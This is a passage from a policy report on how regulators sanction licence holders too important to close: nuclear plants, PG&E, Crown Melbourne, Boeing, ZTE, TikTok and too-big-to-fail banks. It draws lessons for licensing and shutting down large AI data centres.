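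The French regulator identified 18 reactors with suspect parts in their steam generators. Some of the steel contained too much carbon, which can make it brittle. In October 2016 the regulator gave the state-controlled utility EDF three months to stop and inspect five of the reactors, without waiting for their next planned outages. Including those closed for routine maintenance, about 20 of France's 58 reactors were off in November. Electricity prices rose sharply, and France relied more on imports and fossil fuels. Most of the reactors returned that winter.

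In both countries the state owned most or all of the company that ran the reactors, so the shutdowns also imposed losses on the government. Korea's regulator demanded an immediate stop because it knew the certificates were false. France's regulator was dealing with a possible weakness in the metal and allowed three months, which let EDF spread out the inspections. Such a deadline reduces collateral harm, but it is safe only if the estimate of the danger in the meantime is right, and at Davis-Besse that estimate was wrong.

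### What makes a shutdown believable

These cases suggest that regulators can shut down an expensive plant if the shutdown is temporary, a rule requires permission to restart, the grid can replace the electricity and the alternative is a disaster that everyone can picture. But a few famous cases cannot prove this, and they are a biased sample. If the cavity at Davis-Besse had not existed, hardly anyone would remember that the NRC had agreed to wait, and similar compromises at other plants may have gone unnoticed.

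In every case, the regulator set conditions for ending the shutdown, and its length depended largely on how quickly the owner met them. Officials did not have to defend a particular number of months as a fair punishment, and they could tell customers that the company was responsible for the delay. A suspension can become permanent, as it did for Millstone's Unit 1, but there the owner made the final decision.

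The restart rule may be more important than it looks, because refusing a restart may be easier than ordering a stop. Only Peach Bottom and the Korean case involved orders to stop reactors immediately for management or paperwork failures. Davis-Besse and Millstone had already stopped when the NRC began to withhold permission to restart, and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had been off for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists complains in its *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) that the NRC kept Fort Calhoun off until its owner had fixed known defects but let the two reactors at Diablo Canyon keep running. The group treats this as inconsistency, but the explanation may be that Fort Calhoun was already off.

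Regulators get regular chances to refuse a restart, because reactors stop for refuelling and inspection. American reactors stop for refuelling every 18 months to two years. TEPCO plans to run Unit 6 of its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant until its next regular inspection in April 2027, according to Adnkronos' *(Update) Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs*. The owner has already arranged for other plants to cover the output lost during each stop. In Kydland and Prescott's terms, the regulator only has to withhold permission, rather than carry out a painful threat after the fact.

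Spare electricity makes it easier for a regulator to shut down a plant, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Regulators in Korea and France shut down reactors when electricity supplies were tight. In Ohio, the grid could have replaced one reactor's output for 47 days, but the NRC still let the reactor keep running.

The visibility of the danger explains the Ohio case better. Anyone can understand why operators should not sleep while running a reactor. At Davis-Besse, engineers had only estimated the probability of cracks until workers opened the lid. Once there were photographs of the cavity, the NRC kept the reactor off for two years. If visibility is the main difference, regulators will find it hardest to close a site in the case that matters most for AI, when inspectors suspect a dangerous training run but cannot yet show any damage.

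### Where the comparison with data centres fails

Reactor owners and regulators agree on what safe operation means. Each licence sets numerical limits on temperature, pressure and equipment, based on decades of experiments and accidents. A law can set precise limits on a data centre's chips and FLOP, and inspectors could check some of them. But experts disagree about how much danger a run above the limit creates, so a company could argue that its violation was harmless, and many officials could not explain why it was wrong. This is another reason to tie any automatic shutdown to things that inspectors can count.

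Electricity is also unusually easy to replace. Households cannot tell which plant their power comes from, and grid operators keep reserves because any large plant may fail. No one is obliged to keep spare AI chips for a competitor's customers, and a customer may have built its software around one company's model. A regulator could try to create a similar reserve by requiring operators to arrange backup capacity before they receive a licence.

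Nuclear inspectors had decades of practice and full-time access to the plants, and they still missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. A new data centre agency would start without comparable staff or records. It would also have to determine whether a data centre was training a model or serving customers, a distinction with no close equivalent at a reactor. Shutting down a reactor stops it from adding to the danger, but a company whose data centre was shut down could keep using a finished model it had already copied to another site.

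The biggest difference between nuclear plants and data centres may be how quickly a data centre would lose value while shut. Davis-Besse reopened after 25 months and sold the same electricity at the market price. If the growth trend that Epoch AI finds continued, a data centre that was the largest when it closed would reopen 25 months later with about a twelfth of the capacity of the new largest one, and many of its chips would be nearly obsolete. A shutdown as long as those usual for nuclear plants would therefore be close to revocation, and companies would fight it as hard. A comparable temporary sanction for a data centre would have to last weeks, with restart conditions that inspectors can check in that time. Rebuilding a company's management, as happened at Peach Bottom and Millstone, takes much longer.

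## Other licence holders too important to close

Bank and nuclear regulators have the longest records, but governments have also had to decide what to do when a company in another industry broke the law and many people depended on it. PG&E, Crown Melbourne, Boeing, ZTE and TikTok each received a different sanction. ZTE and TikTok held no licence that a regulator could revoke, but American orders threatened to stop their business much as revoking a licence would.

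### PG&E's six steps

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power and gas to about 16 million people in northern and central California. Its equipment started several catastrophic wildfires, including one that killed 85 people in 2018. The company went bankrupt the next year with more than $71 billion in assets, according to T&D World's *We are at a turning point*.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) grants PG&E its licence, which the state calls a certificate of public convenience and necessity. In May 2020 the CPUC approved the company's plan to leave bankruptcy on condition that PG&E accept a new set of graduated sanctions, the six-step *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement Process*.

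| Step | Main triggers | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Enhanced reporting | PG&E has no approved wildfire plan, or makes too little progress on safety targets or spending | It must submit a plan to correct the fault within 20 days |
| 2. Oversight of management | It fails to carry out the Step 1 plan, conceals a systemic safety problem, or destroys 1,000 or more homes or commercial buildings, apparently through imprudence or rule-breaking | More inspections, spot audits and quarterly appearances before the CPUC |
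| 3. Independent monitor | It fails to carry out the Step 2 plan, or loses its state safety certificate | An outside monitor helps write the plan and must certify it |
| 4. Chief restructuring officer | It fails under the monitor, or commits repeated or serious violations that threaten public safety | PG&E must hire an outside executive, from an approved list, with full responsibility for the plan |
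| 5. Receiver | It fails to carry out the Step 4 plan | The CPUC asks a court for a receiver, who would run the company but could not sell it |
| 6. Licence review | The receiver gives up after at least nine months, a court refuses to appoint one, or 18 months pass without a remedy | The CPUC may add conditions to the licence or revoke it |

PG&E would normally move up one step at a time, but the CPUC can place it directly on a higher step if one of that step's triggers occurs. PG&E can leave any step, usually by completing the plan on time.

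Fire victims and the state's consumer advocate objected to the threshold of 1,000 buildings. The advocate pointed out that a utility could destroy 999 a year for three years without setting off that trigger. This is a drawback of Schelling's advice to make triggers precise, because the company then knows how much damage it can do without setting them off. The CPUC kept the number and replied that it could still use its ordinary powers to investigate and fine a utility when the damage fell below the threshold.

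PG&E wanted at least 12 months between the upper steps, arguing that investors would otherwise expect rapid escalation and charge more to lend. The CPUC refused, saying PG&E faced closer scrutiny only because its safety record was so bad. If PG&E was right about investors, a believable series of sanctions raises a company's borrowing costs before the regulator uses it, and a data centre financed by debt would be especially sensitive to that increase.

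The CPUC argued that revocation was a real power, noting that it had revoked the operating authority of 43 telephone companies in 2010 and another 106 in 2012. But it called revoking the licence of a company like PG&E a large and complex task. San Francisco objected that the six steps would take years to reach a licence review, and that even then nobody would have worked out who would supply the electricity instead.

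The city began trying to buy PG&E's local network in 2019, and in July 2021 it asked the CPUC to set a price. Davis Vanguard's *Senate Energy Committee Blocks PG&E Breakup Bill* (2026), which relies heavily on the bill sponsor's account, reports that the law allows 180 days for this step and that it had taken more than four and a half years. A bill to speed up such exits failed in committee in April 2026. Revocation would still cause enormous collateral harm as long as no other company or city is ready to take over.

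PG&E has reached only Step 1, where the CPUC placed it on 15 April 2021 because in 2020 the company had not prioritised clearing trees around the power lines with the highest fire risk. The CPUC warned that it might move PG&E to a higher step if the work did not improve, and in August its president told the company that staff were considering whether to recommend this. The timeline in the CPUC's *Enhanced Oversight and Enforcement of PG&E* lists the president's message but no move to a higher step.

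PG&E left Step 1 on 1 December 2022, after almost 20 months. According to NBC Bay Area, the CPUC's executive director told the commissioners that the company's crews were by then doing most of their enhanced tree clearing in the areas of greatest danger. She claimed only that the oversight had corrected "this specific safety failure". That seems fair, because the fault was narrow, inspectors could check the remedy on a map, and the company knew what it had to do to leave Step 1.

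PG&E's wider record is harder to interpret. Two major fires started while it was on Step 1. The Dixie fire, which its equipment started in July 2021, destroyed about 1,300 structures, though the Step 2 trigger would count only homes and commercial buildings. The Mosquito fire burned more than 75,000 acres in September 2022. Lutz (2026), in *PG&E faces $22M penalty for Mosquito Fire under proposed agreement*, reports that investigators found violations of the state's rules for building and maintaining power lines. PG&E (2026) says that its equipment caused no major wildfire in 2023, 2024 or 2025. It has buried more than 1,210 miles of line since 2021, but bankruptcy, criminal convictions and huge legal claims also pushed it to improve, so Step 1 can explain only part of the improvement.

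Customers may pay for much of the damage. In November 2026 the CPUC was considering a proposal to spare PG&E most of the cost of the Dixie fire and the 2019 Kincade fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom’s utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026). The proposal rejected consumer groups' claims that the company had been negligent. A finding of negligence would have made shareholders contribute. In the same month the CPUC approved two rate rises that let PG&E charge customers $2.2 billion. A monopoly can sometimes pass its losses on to the customers the regulator is protecting, which makes L, the company's own loss from a sanction, smaller than it looks. A data centre operator would find it harder to pass on its losses, because AI companies compete for customers.

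### Crown Melbourne and its special manager

Crown Melbourne holds an exclusive licence to run the city's casino. In 2021 the state of Victoria appointed a former judge, Ray Finkelstein, to lead the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, a public inquiry with legal powers to compel evidence. It found that Crown had helped wealthy Chinese customers move up to A$160 million out of China by disguising gambling money as hotel payments. It also found that Crown had underpaid its casino tax, hidden this from the regulator, given the regulator false information, and neglected people with gambling problems.

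Finkelstein concluded that Crown was unfit to hold its licence and that no other finding was open to him. He still recommended that Crown keep it for two years. He accepted that the integrity of the licensing system required cancellation, but cancellation risked considerable harm to the state's economy and to innocent third parties. He wrote that the deciding factor was that Crown had replaced its board and begun expensive reforms. He admitted that people could legitimately criticise either choice.

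Under his plan, the state would appoint a *special manager* to oversee the casino at Crown's expense. The special manager would have the rights of a director except a vote, and could order the board to act or not to act. Refusing an order would be an offence. The state adopted the idea, and Stephen O'Bryan, a barrister, took up the post on 1 January 2022. Crown's board and managers still ran the business, so he was not an appointed operator.

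Finkelstein also changed what would happen if officials did nothing. After the special manager delivered his final report, the regulator had about 90 days, until 14 April 2024, to declare itself "clearly satisfied" that Crown was fit. Otherwise, Crown would lose its licence automatically.

The state replaced the old regulator with the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC) and raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million. The new body took five disciplinary actions over Crown's earlier conduct and fined it A$250 million in total. Under the old maximum, five fines could have totalled at most A$5 million. According to the VGCCC's *Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2024), the actions concerned the disguised payments through China UnionPay cards, unpaid taxes, the misuse of bank cheques and blank cheques, and two sets of failures to protect gamblers.

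The regulator also prepared to run the casino without Crown. *Crown Melbourne Ltd* (Thorn 2024), an address by the regulator's chair, calls these preparations "Plan B". In early 2022 the regulator found that Crown, unlike other large gambling licensees, had never had to write a workable plan for handing over the business. Parliament strengthened the law on statutory managers, who could take over a casino after its operator lost the licence. The regulator hired an insolvency adviser and kept the adviser ready to serve as statutory manager. It also negotiated agreements under which Crown's parent company would keep providing shared services if Crown were dismissed.

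Thorn reasoned that the regulator could not judge Crown honestly if it feared what would follow an adverse finding. Resolution plans for banks have the same purpose, but they usually end in a sale or a bankruptcy court, whereas the casino would have opened the next day with the same staff. An equivalent plan for a data centre would need the operator's software and passwords as well as its building. It would also have to settle in advance who keeps the machines running when the parent company has strong reasons not to cooperate.

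On 13 March 2024, the VGCCC declared itself clearly satisfied and let Crown keep its licence (*Decision and Reasons for Decision*, 2024), so nobody had to use the fallback plan. O'Bryan had found no sign that the old systemic failures continued, although he warned that cultural change would take longer.

Crown also had a new owner, the investment firm Blackstone, which bought its parent company in 2022 for about A$8.9 billion. None of the old directors remained. The fines came to less than 3 per cent of that price, and Blackstone's company paid most of them, for conduct under the previous owners. The old shareholders would presumably have received much less for the business if the state had cancelled its licence in 2021.

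Later breaches were smaller. The regulator fined Crown A$2 million for letting 242 people who had asked to be excluded from the casino gamble there between October 2023 and May 2024, according to Focus Gaming News' *Crown Melbourne hit with US$1.34m fine for breaching self-exclusion rules*. It blamed weak systems, not intent. Some of the breaches happened while the regulator was deciding whether Crown was fit to hold its licence. The regulator will review the licence again in 2027.

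Fines are also harder to use against a financially weak company, because a large one could force it to close. Star, a rival casino company, told an Australian court that any penalty above A$100 million for its money-laundering failures would force it into liquidation. The Otago Daily Times' *Aussie casino given monster fine for money-laundering breaches* reports that the judge fined Star A$260 million, payable in four instalments over 19 months, and that the fine left it on the brink of administration. A developer with one debt-financed data centre could make the same argument, but a company the size of Google could not.

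### Boeing's output cap

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Factory workers had removed the bolts that held it and not put them back. Nobody died, but two crashes of an earlier version of the aircraft had killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses aircraft makers in the United States, grounded 171 aircraft with the same panel until airlines had inspected them.

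The FAA could have suspended or revoked Boeing's production certificate, its permission to build aircraft to an approved design. Instead, on 24 January it capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control. It also sent more inspectors to the factories and gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan.

Stopping production altogether would have hurt airlines, thousands of suppliers and Boeing's own workers. The airlines could not easily buy elsewhere, because Airbus, the only comparable manufacturer, had sold most of its production for years ahead. Customers of a capped bank can usually switch to another bank, but AI companies looking for large blocks of computing power are closer to the airlines' position.

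For more than a year the cap did not limit production, because Boeing built fewer than 38 a month. It had slowed the line to fix its problems, and a strike stopped work in autumn 2024. Southwest Airlines, which flies only the 737, began that year expecting 79 new aircraft and by April expected 20, but Boeing's slowdown explains more of that shortfall than the cap does. Boeing reached 38 a month in mid-2025. In October 2025, after inspecting its production lines, the FAA let it build 42. Boeing planned to go to 47 in 2026 and then to continue in steps of five, at least six months apart. Each step needs the FAA's agreement.

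The FAA and Boeing tracked six measures of quality, including how many hours workers spent redoing faulty work and how much work remained unfinished when an aircraft left its station. The measures improved enough for the FAA to allow the increase. In September 2025 it also let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some 737 MAX aircraft, a task the FAA had done itself since 2019. This is decent evidence of better manufacturing, though Boeing, which lost almost $12 billion in 2024, also had strong commercial reasons to improve.

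Fines mattered much less than the production cap. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for hundreds of violations around the time of the accident. If a 737 MAX sells for about $55 million, an illustrative price, being unable to deliver one extra aircraft costs Boeing more than 17 times as much in revenue. The FAA could also loosen the cap in stages. It could allow four more aircraft a month, watch the results, and withhold the next five if quality fell, without having to announce a punishment.

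The FAA's cap, like a cap on a data centre's chips, did not affect equipment already in use. The FAA needed the grounding order for the 737s already flying.

### Cutting off ZTE's suppliers

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran and agreed to pay $892 million. The US Commerce Department also drew up a seven-year ban on ZTE buying American goods, but suspended it as long as the company kept to its settlement. ZTE told officials that it had disciplined 35 employees involved in the scheme, but it had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses.

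The department discovered this and activated the ban on 15 April 2018. American companies supplied about a quarter of ZTE's components, including the Qualcomm chips in many of its phones, and Google licensed it software. On 9 May, ZTE announced that its main business had stopped.

Officials had carried out a threat that could have destroyed a company with about 75,000 employees. Most of the harm fell in China, so the Commerce Department had little collateral harm at home to weigh, much like the New York regulator that threatened Standard Chartered. It also needed only American suppliers to obey, so it did not have to enter any ZTE buildings.

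President Trump was negotiating trade with China at the time. On 13 May he announced that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were working to get ZTE back into business, and complained that too many Chinese jobs had been lost. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow (a deposit it would lose if it committed another violation), replace its board and senior managers within 30 days, and fund for ten years a compliance team chosen by the department. The department lifted the ban on 13 July. The Senate had voted to restore it, but Congress dropped that clause from the final law.

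ZTE's seven-year ban lasted 89 days. Other companies may expect a similar deal, although few would choose to go through what ZTE did. The new settlement included another suspended ban, this time for ten years, which ZTE had good reason to take seriously. Even so, an American judge found in 2022 that ZTE had broken its probation through a scheme to bring researchers into the country on improper visas. He imposed no further penalty and let the probation end.

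The sanction worked within weeks because ZTE needed a constant supply of parts. Both this sanction and Belfield's idea of refusing chips to a company that breaks the rules would do much less to a data centre that already has its chips. But AI companies can be vulnerable in other ways, and a 2026 order against models made by the developer Anthropic resembles the one against ZTE.

### The TikTok ban that nobody enforced

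In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of TikTok, its video app, by 19 January 2025. If ByteDance missed the deadline, the law barred app stores from distributing TikTok and hosting companies from running it. Those that broke the ban could be fined up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so a large app store or host could in theory have owed $850 billion.

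Congress let the president extend the deadline only once, by up to 90 days, if he certified that a sale was well under way. The Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent on 17 January 2025. As written, the law was close to the simple rules that Kydland and Prescott recommend.

TikTok shut itself down in the United States late on 18 January and returned the next day, after President-elect Trump promised to delay the ban. On 20 January he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, although nobody had certified a sale. He extended that order four times. The law left enforcement to the attorney general, who answers to the president, so no regulator or court stepped in to collect the fines.

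Private companies took the threat more seriously for a while. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their American app stores until 13 February, when they had written assurances from the attorney general. A later administration could have reversed the policy of non-enforcement and sued them. Very large penalties on a violator's suppliers may therefore have some effect even when the government does not want to impose them, at least until it promises not to.

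The sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year after the deadline. Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15 per cent of a new company that runs the American app. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just under the 20 per cent at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled, and it licenses its recommendation software to the new company. Some members of Congress doubted that the deal satisfied the law, which forbids cooperation over that software. Oracle, which had risked the fines by hosting TikTok's American data, became a part-owner.

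The threat had some effect, because ByteDance gave up control of the app after resisting any sale for years. But it sold after a year of extra time and on terms the president accepted, and the ban itself had interrupted the service for less than a day.

### Comparing the five

| Company | Sanction | Who bore the cost | Did the government carry it out? | Did conduct change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
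| PG&E | Six steps, ending in a licence review | PG&E for the corrective work; customers for part of the fire costs | Step 1 only, for almost 20 months | It fixed its tree-clearing priorities. The effect on fires is unclear |
| Crown Melbourne | Automatic revocation unless it reformed under a special manager; A$250 million in fines | Crown, mostly under its new owner | Manager and fines yes. It passed the test, so no revocation | Largely, according to the regulator that oversaw it, with later breaches |
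| Boeing | Cap of 38 aircraft a month | Boeing, and airlines waiting for aircraft | Yes, rising to 42 after 21 months | Manufacturing quality improved |
| ZTE | Ban on buying from American suppliers | ZTE, its workers and customers, and American suppliers | Yes, but for 89 days of seven years | New managers, then a breach of probation |
| TikTok | Sale or ban | ByteDance, which lost control; users for less than a day | No | A partial sale, a year late |

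These cases were selected because each involved a different sanction and became famous, so the fourth column can't be used to calculate a rate. A list like this leaves out threats that worked before there was a violation or a headline. It also leaves out most of the small companies whose licences regulators do revoke, such as the 149 Californian telephone companies.

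## What statistical studies find about enforcement against large firms

Economists have used bond prices, reactor inspections and pollution reports to study enforcement in many more cases than the few famous ones. No country has licensed large AI data centres for long enough to produce such records, so the evidence comes from other industries, mostly banking.

### What lenders charge a bank that is too big to fail

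A firm is *too big to fail* if its closure would do so much harm to others that people expect the state to prevent it. Lenders who expect a rescue accept a lower interest rate, so the rate reveals something about what they expect. In a simple model,

s = d × (1 − r) × m

where s is the extra interest a bank pays compared with a safe borrower, d is the chance that it becomes insolvent within a year, r is the chance that the government then protects its lenders, and m is the share of the loan they would otherwise lose. Suppose d is 1 per cent and m is 60 per cent. Lenders who expect no rescue charge an extra 0.6 per cent, or 60 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). Lenders who think a rescue is 75 per cent likely charge only 15.

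Researchers can observe s but have to estimate everything else. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2014) tried three methods. The simplest compares the bond yields of systemically important banks with those of other banks. The IMF considers this unreliable and sometimes misleading, since the two groups may differ in risk. The second estimates what a bank's debt should cost from its share price, and the third uses the amount of government support that credit rating agencies assume.

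| Region | Borrowing advantage in 2013 (basis points) | Yearly value to the largest global banks, 2011–12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | At least 15 | $15–70 billion |
| Japan | 25–60 | $25–110 billion |
| United Kingdom | 20–60 | $20–110 billion |
| Euro area | 60–90 | Up to $90–300 billion |

The ranges are wide because different methods give different estimates. The dollar values also rest on the assumption that the advantage applies to everything a bank owes, including deposits the state already insures.

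The US Government Accountability Office was less sure that large banks' borrowing advantage had lasted. Its *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) used 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013 to compare the bond costs of a bank with $1 trillion in assets and one with $10 billion, holding credit risk and other characteristics equal. The larger bank had lower costs in all 42 models in 2008 and 2009, but higher costs in more than half of them from 2011 to 2013.

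Investors may have stopped expecting rescues, or insolvency may have become so unlikely that the chance of a rescue hardly affected the interest rate. In the formula, lowering d from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent shrinks the difference in interest rate between no rescue and a 75 per cent chance of one from 45 basis points to about two. GAO found some support for the second explanation. When it assumed that credit risk in 2010 to 2013 was as high as during the crisis, its results suggested that the large banks might again have paid less.

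### Whether the reforms made closure more believable

The reforms after 2008 included resolution plans, higher capital and a requirement for the largest banks to issue debt that would absorb losses if they failed. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), a consultation report, examined whether investors considered these reforms credible. It found that the largest banks' borrowing advantage had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as high as before the crisis. Liberty Street Economics' *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), from the New York Fed's research blog, gives the same summary.

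The FSB does not claim that the reforms caused the fall, because interest rates and other regulations changed at the same time. The years before 2007 are also a poor baseline, since investors were underestimating risk generally. Countries that had gone further with the reforms had smaller advantages, but those countries may differ in other ways.

One of the FSB's comparisons avoids much of this problem. A large bank often consists of a holding company and the operating banks it owns. If the group failed and regulators followed their plan, lenders to the holding company would lose money first and the operating banks would stay open. Since 2014, insurance against a default by the holding company has become more expensive relative to insurance against a default by its operating banks. Because the comparison is within the same group, differences in management or business between groups cannot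 explain the gap.

The final report concluded that the reforms had made closure more credible, and the FSB (2021) cited market indicators when announcing it. But few banks had gone through the new procedures, as the FSB acknowledges in the preface, so the evidence is indirect. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, his comments on the consultation report, the economist Martin Hellwig argues that the problem "is still with us" and that the FSB took too narrow a view of what bank capital does.

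An addendum to the FSB's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2021) uses share prices to estimate how much lower a return investors accept from the most important banks. Compared with other large banks, this advantage rose from 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points a year between March and August 2020. It had peaked at between 3 and 7 points in February 2009, depending on the comparison group. Governments were supporting the whole economy in 2020, and the addendum reports mixed evidence that large firms in other industries also gained. Still, investors' expectation that governments would rescue the most important banks seems to have grown again during the pandemic.

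*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that investors changed their minds. It estimates that the largest American banks pay roughly 170 per cent more for wholesale debt than they did before the crisis at the same risk of insolvency. In the simple model, with d and m unchanged, this means the chance of no rescue is 2.7 times what it was. That change is easier to measure than the chance itself. If lenders once thought a rescue 75 per cent likely, they would now put it at about 33 per cent, and if they once thought it 90 per cent likely, they would now put it at 73 per cent.

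The data run from 2001 to 2022, according to the ANU College of Business and Economics, so they end before the government protected every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank. Weekly deposit figures show money moving to the largest American banks during the 2023 panic, although those banks did not raise their rates. The pattern remained after economists allowed for uninsured deposits and unrealised losses, two characteristics of the banks that failed. Uninsured deposits grew faster at the most important banks than at other large ones. Uninsured depositors would gain most from an implicit guarantee, but they may simply have trusted the stricter rules for big banks.

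### Using the same method on a data centre

All these studies measure whether lenders expect a rescue from insolvency, not whether a regulator would revoke a licence for misconduct. A bank that lenders expect the state to rescue might still face heavy punishment. BNP Paribas, for example, pleaded guilty and paid almost $9 billion, and its lenders didn't need any help.

The method could still be useful. If lenders to a data centre think there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the regulator will revoke the licence, and that they would then lose half their money, they should ask for another 50 basis points of interest. That comes to $135 million a year on the $27 billion that Meta's partners borrowed for the Hyperion site. If a licensing law passed and borrowing costs did not change, lenders would be judging revocation very unlikely.

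If lenders charge little extra for the risk of revocation, they might believe that the company will obey the rules or that the regulator will back down. GAO's estimates for banks have the same problem, because they mix the chance of failure with the chance of rescue. Interest rates on data centre loans would also be hard to interpret where a parent company guarantees the debt, as Meta does. The best comparison would be between two loans to one company, secured on similar sites, one in a country with a licensing law and the other in a country without one.

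### Whether large and connected firms are punished less

In Gordon and Hafer's model (*Flexing Muscle*, 2005), a company's political spending shows regulators that it is willing to fight their decisions politically, which can discourage enforcement before any violation comes to light. They predicted that large donors would comply less than small ones, yet be monitored less. They found strong evidence for this in NRC inspections of privately operated plants, matched with the parent companies' political spending.

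If inspectors check large donors less often, they should also miss more of those donors' violations, so the true gap in compliance may be wider than the recorded one. But donations in Gordon and Hafer's study were not randomly assigned, and some other characteristic of a utility might explain both its spending and its record. The result concerns p, the chance of detection in the earlier formula, as much as the regulator's willingness to punish. A regulator might never consider revoking the licence of a data centre company with enough influence.

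The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices financial markets. Gadinis (2012) compared its cases against large and small brokerage firms before the financial crisis. For similar violations, defendants from large firms tended to receive lighter sanctions and were less likely to be barred from the industry, the sanction closest to losing a licence. Correia (2014) found that politically connected companies were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid smaller penalties when they did.

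The legal scholar Brandon Garrett collected data on federal corporate prosecutions for his 2014 book *Too Big to Jail*. The largest companies often received deferred or non-prosecution agreements, and prosecutors charged no individual employees in about two-thirds of those cases. Fines on public companies usually came to well under 1 per cent of their market value.

These studies are consistent with the contrast between TD Bank, which kept its charter, and the small Maltese and Estonian banks that lost theirs. Their common weakness is that they compare penalties only among firms that regulators had already decided to pursue. If an agency ignores minor faults at small firms but investigates everything at large ones, the large firms' cases will on average be less serious, and lighter penalties would be appropriate. The opposite could also happen if large firms talk their way out of the weak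 cases and only the worst remain. Researchers can adjust for the type of violation and the harm it did, but not for evidence that stayed in an agency's files.

### Counting violations that nobody found

Enforcement records contain the violations that inspectors found, which may be a small share of the total. Feinstein (1989) took on this problem with data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections of American reactors. The chance that a record shows a violation is

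chance of a violation × chance that the inspector notices it

Inspection records alone cannot separate how often plants break rules from how often inspectors notice. Feinstein separated the two partly by comparing inspectors, since who inspects a plant should affect whether a violation is noticed but not whether it exists. Suppose inspectors A and B visit similar plants at random, and A reports violations on 30 per cent of visits and B on 15 per cent. If neither invents violations, at least 30 per cent of the plants must be breaking a rule, so B is missing at least half of them. Feinstein found large differences between inspectors and concluded that many violations went undetected. He also linked violations to abnormal events at the plants, which suggests that the rules dealt with real dangers and not only paperwork.

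The method fails if the agency sends its best inspectors to its worst plants, and it cannot count violations that every inspector misses. Inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse for years. A new data centre agency could make the method work by assigning inspectors to sites at random and sending two separate teams to some of them. Otherwise, it could not tell whether a fall in reported violations meant better conduct or worse inspections.

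### Whether sanctions change behaviour

Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills, which have to report their discharges regularly. They estimated that an additional fine in a state reduced violations there by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this came from the regulator's reputation, since other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the mill that was fined. Sanctions without a financial penalty had no detectable effect.

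This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring R, the value of a reputation for carrying out threats. Because the study compares mills across a state before and after fines, it also captures the effect of a fine on other mills, which a case history of one company leaves out. The effect may be smaller for data centres. The mills were numerous, their pollution was reported routinely, and managers knew how to reduce it. A company considering a secret training run knows that the regulator may never see it, and one fine would deter only a handful of other licensees.

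Fines appear to have worked much less well on banks. Standard Chartered paid in 2012 and again in 2014 for related failures. Fines may work better on mills because their faults are easier to see and correct. A mill can adjust a treatment process much faster than a global bank can rebuild its monitoring. PG&E corrected its tree clearing during an enforcement step that required reports but imposed no fine. This conflicts with the finding that only fines work, although one company is weak evidence against a study of a whole industry.

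Studies like this can also overstate the effect of sanctions, because regulators usually punish a company after an unusually bad period, which tends to be followed by a better one even if nobody does anything. Comparing the company with similar ones that had an equally bad year but escaped punishment helps, but for the largest licensees there are often no such companies.

Hausman (2014) had a better comparison group. After several states opened their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to companies whose revenue depended on market prices. Some officials feared the buyers would neglect safety. Hausman compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes over the same years at the others. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and some measures improved.

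A stopped reactor earns nothing, so an owner who sells power at market prices has a strong reason to avoid safety problems. The same reasoning supports sanctions that reduce operating time. The result also gives mild support to forced sales and appointed operators, because new management did not make the plants less safe. But Hausman measured events common enough to count. Davis-Besse came close to a kind of disaster too rare to show up in an average, and a dangerous training run would pose the same kind of risk.

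### What the Wells Fargo cap did

The growth cap on Wells Fargo had a clear start date, and researchers can compare the bank with rivals that the Federal Reserve did not cap. Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia who co-wrote a paper on the cap, put the bank's lost deposits at 2.2 per cent of all American bank deposits, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *What’s next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?*. On total deposits of roughly $17 trillion, that is about $375 billion, well below Wolfe Research's estimate of $540 billion. The data service Risk Quantum found in *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* that the other large American banks grew by between 18.5 and 141.8 per cent from the end of 2017 to early 2025.

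Estimates of lost profit are less certain, because they depend on what the bank would have done without the cap. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reports a Bloomberg estimate of about $4 billion by August 2020. Wells Fargo's income from lending and similar business fell 18 per cent in the second quarter of that year. Its finance chief, who had an interest in blaming the cap, thought the fall might have been half as large without it.

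Event studies give another measure, using movements in share prices. Wells Fargo's shares fell about 9 per cent on the first trading day after the Federal Reserve announced the cap in February 2018, but the American market fell about 4 per cent that day, so only about 5 points of the fall can be due to the cap. When the cap ended in 2025, the shares rose more than 3.5 per cent before trading opened the next day, according to Capital Brief's *Wells Fargo shares rise as US Fed lifts growth cap*. That rise understates the cap's cost, because event studies pick up only what surprises investors, and many already expected the cap to end.

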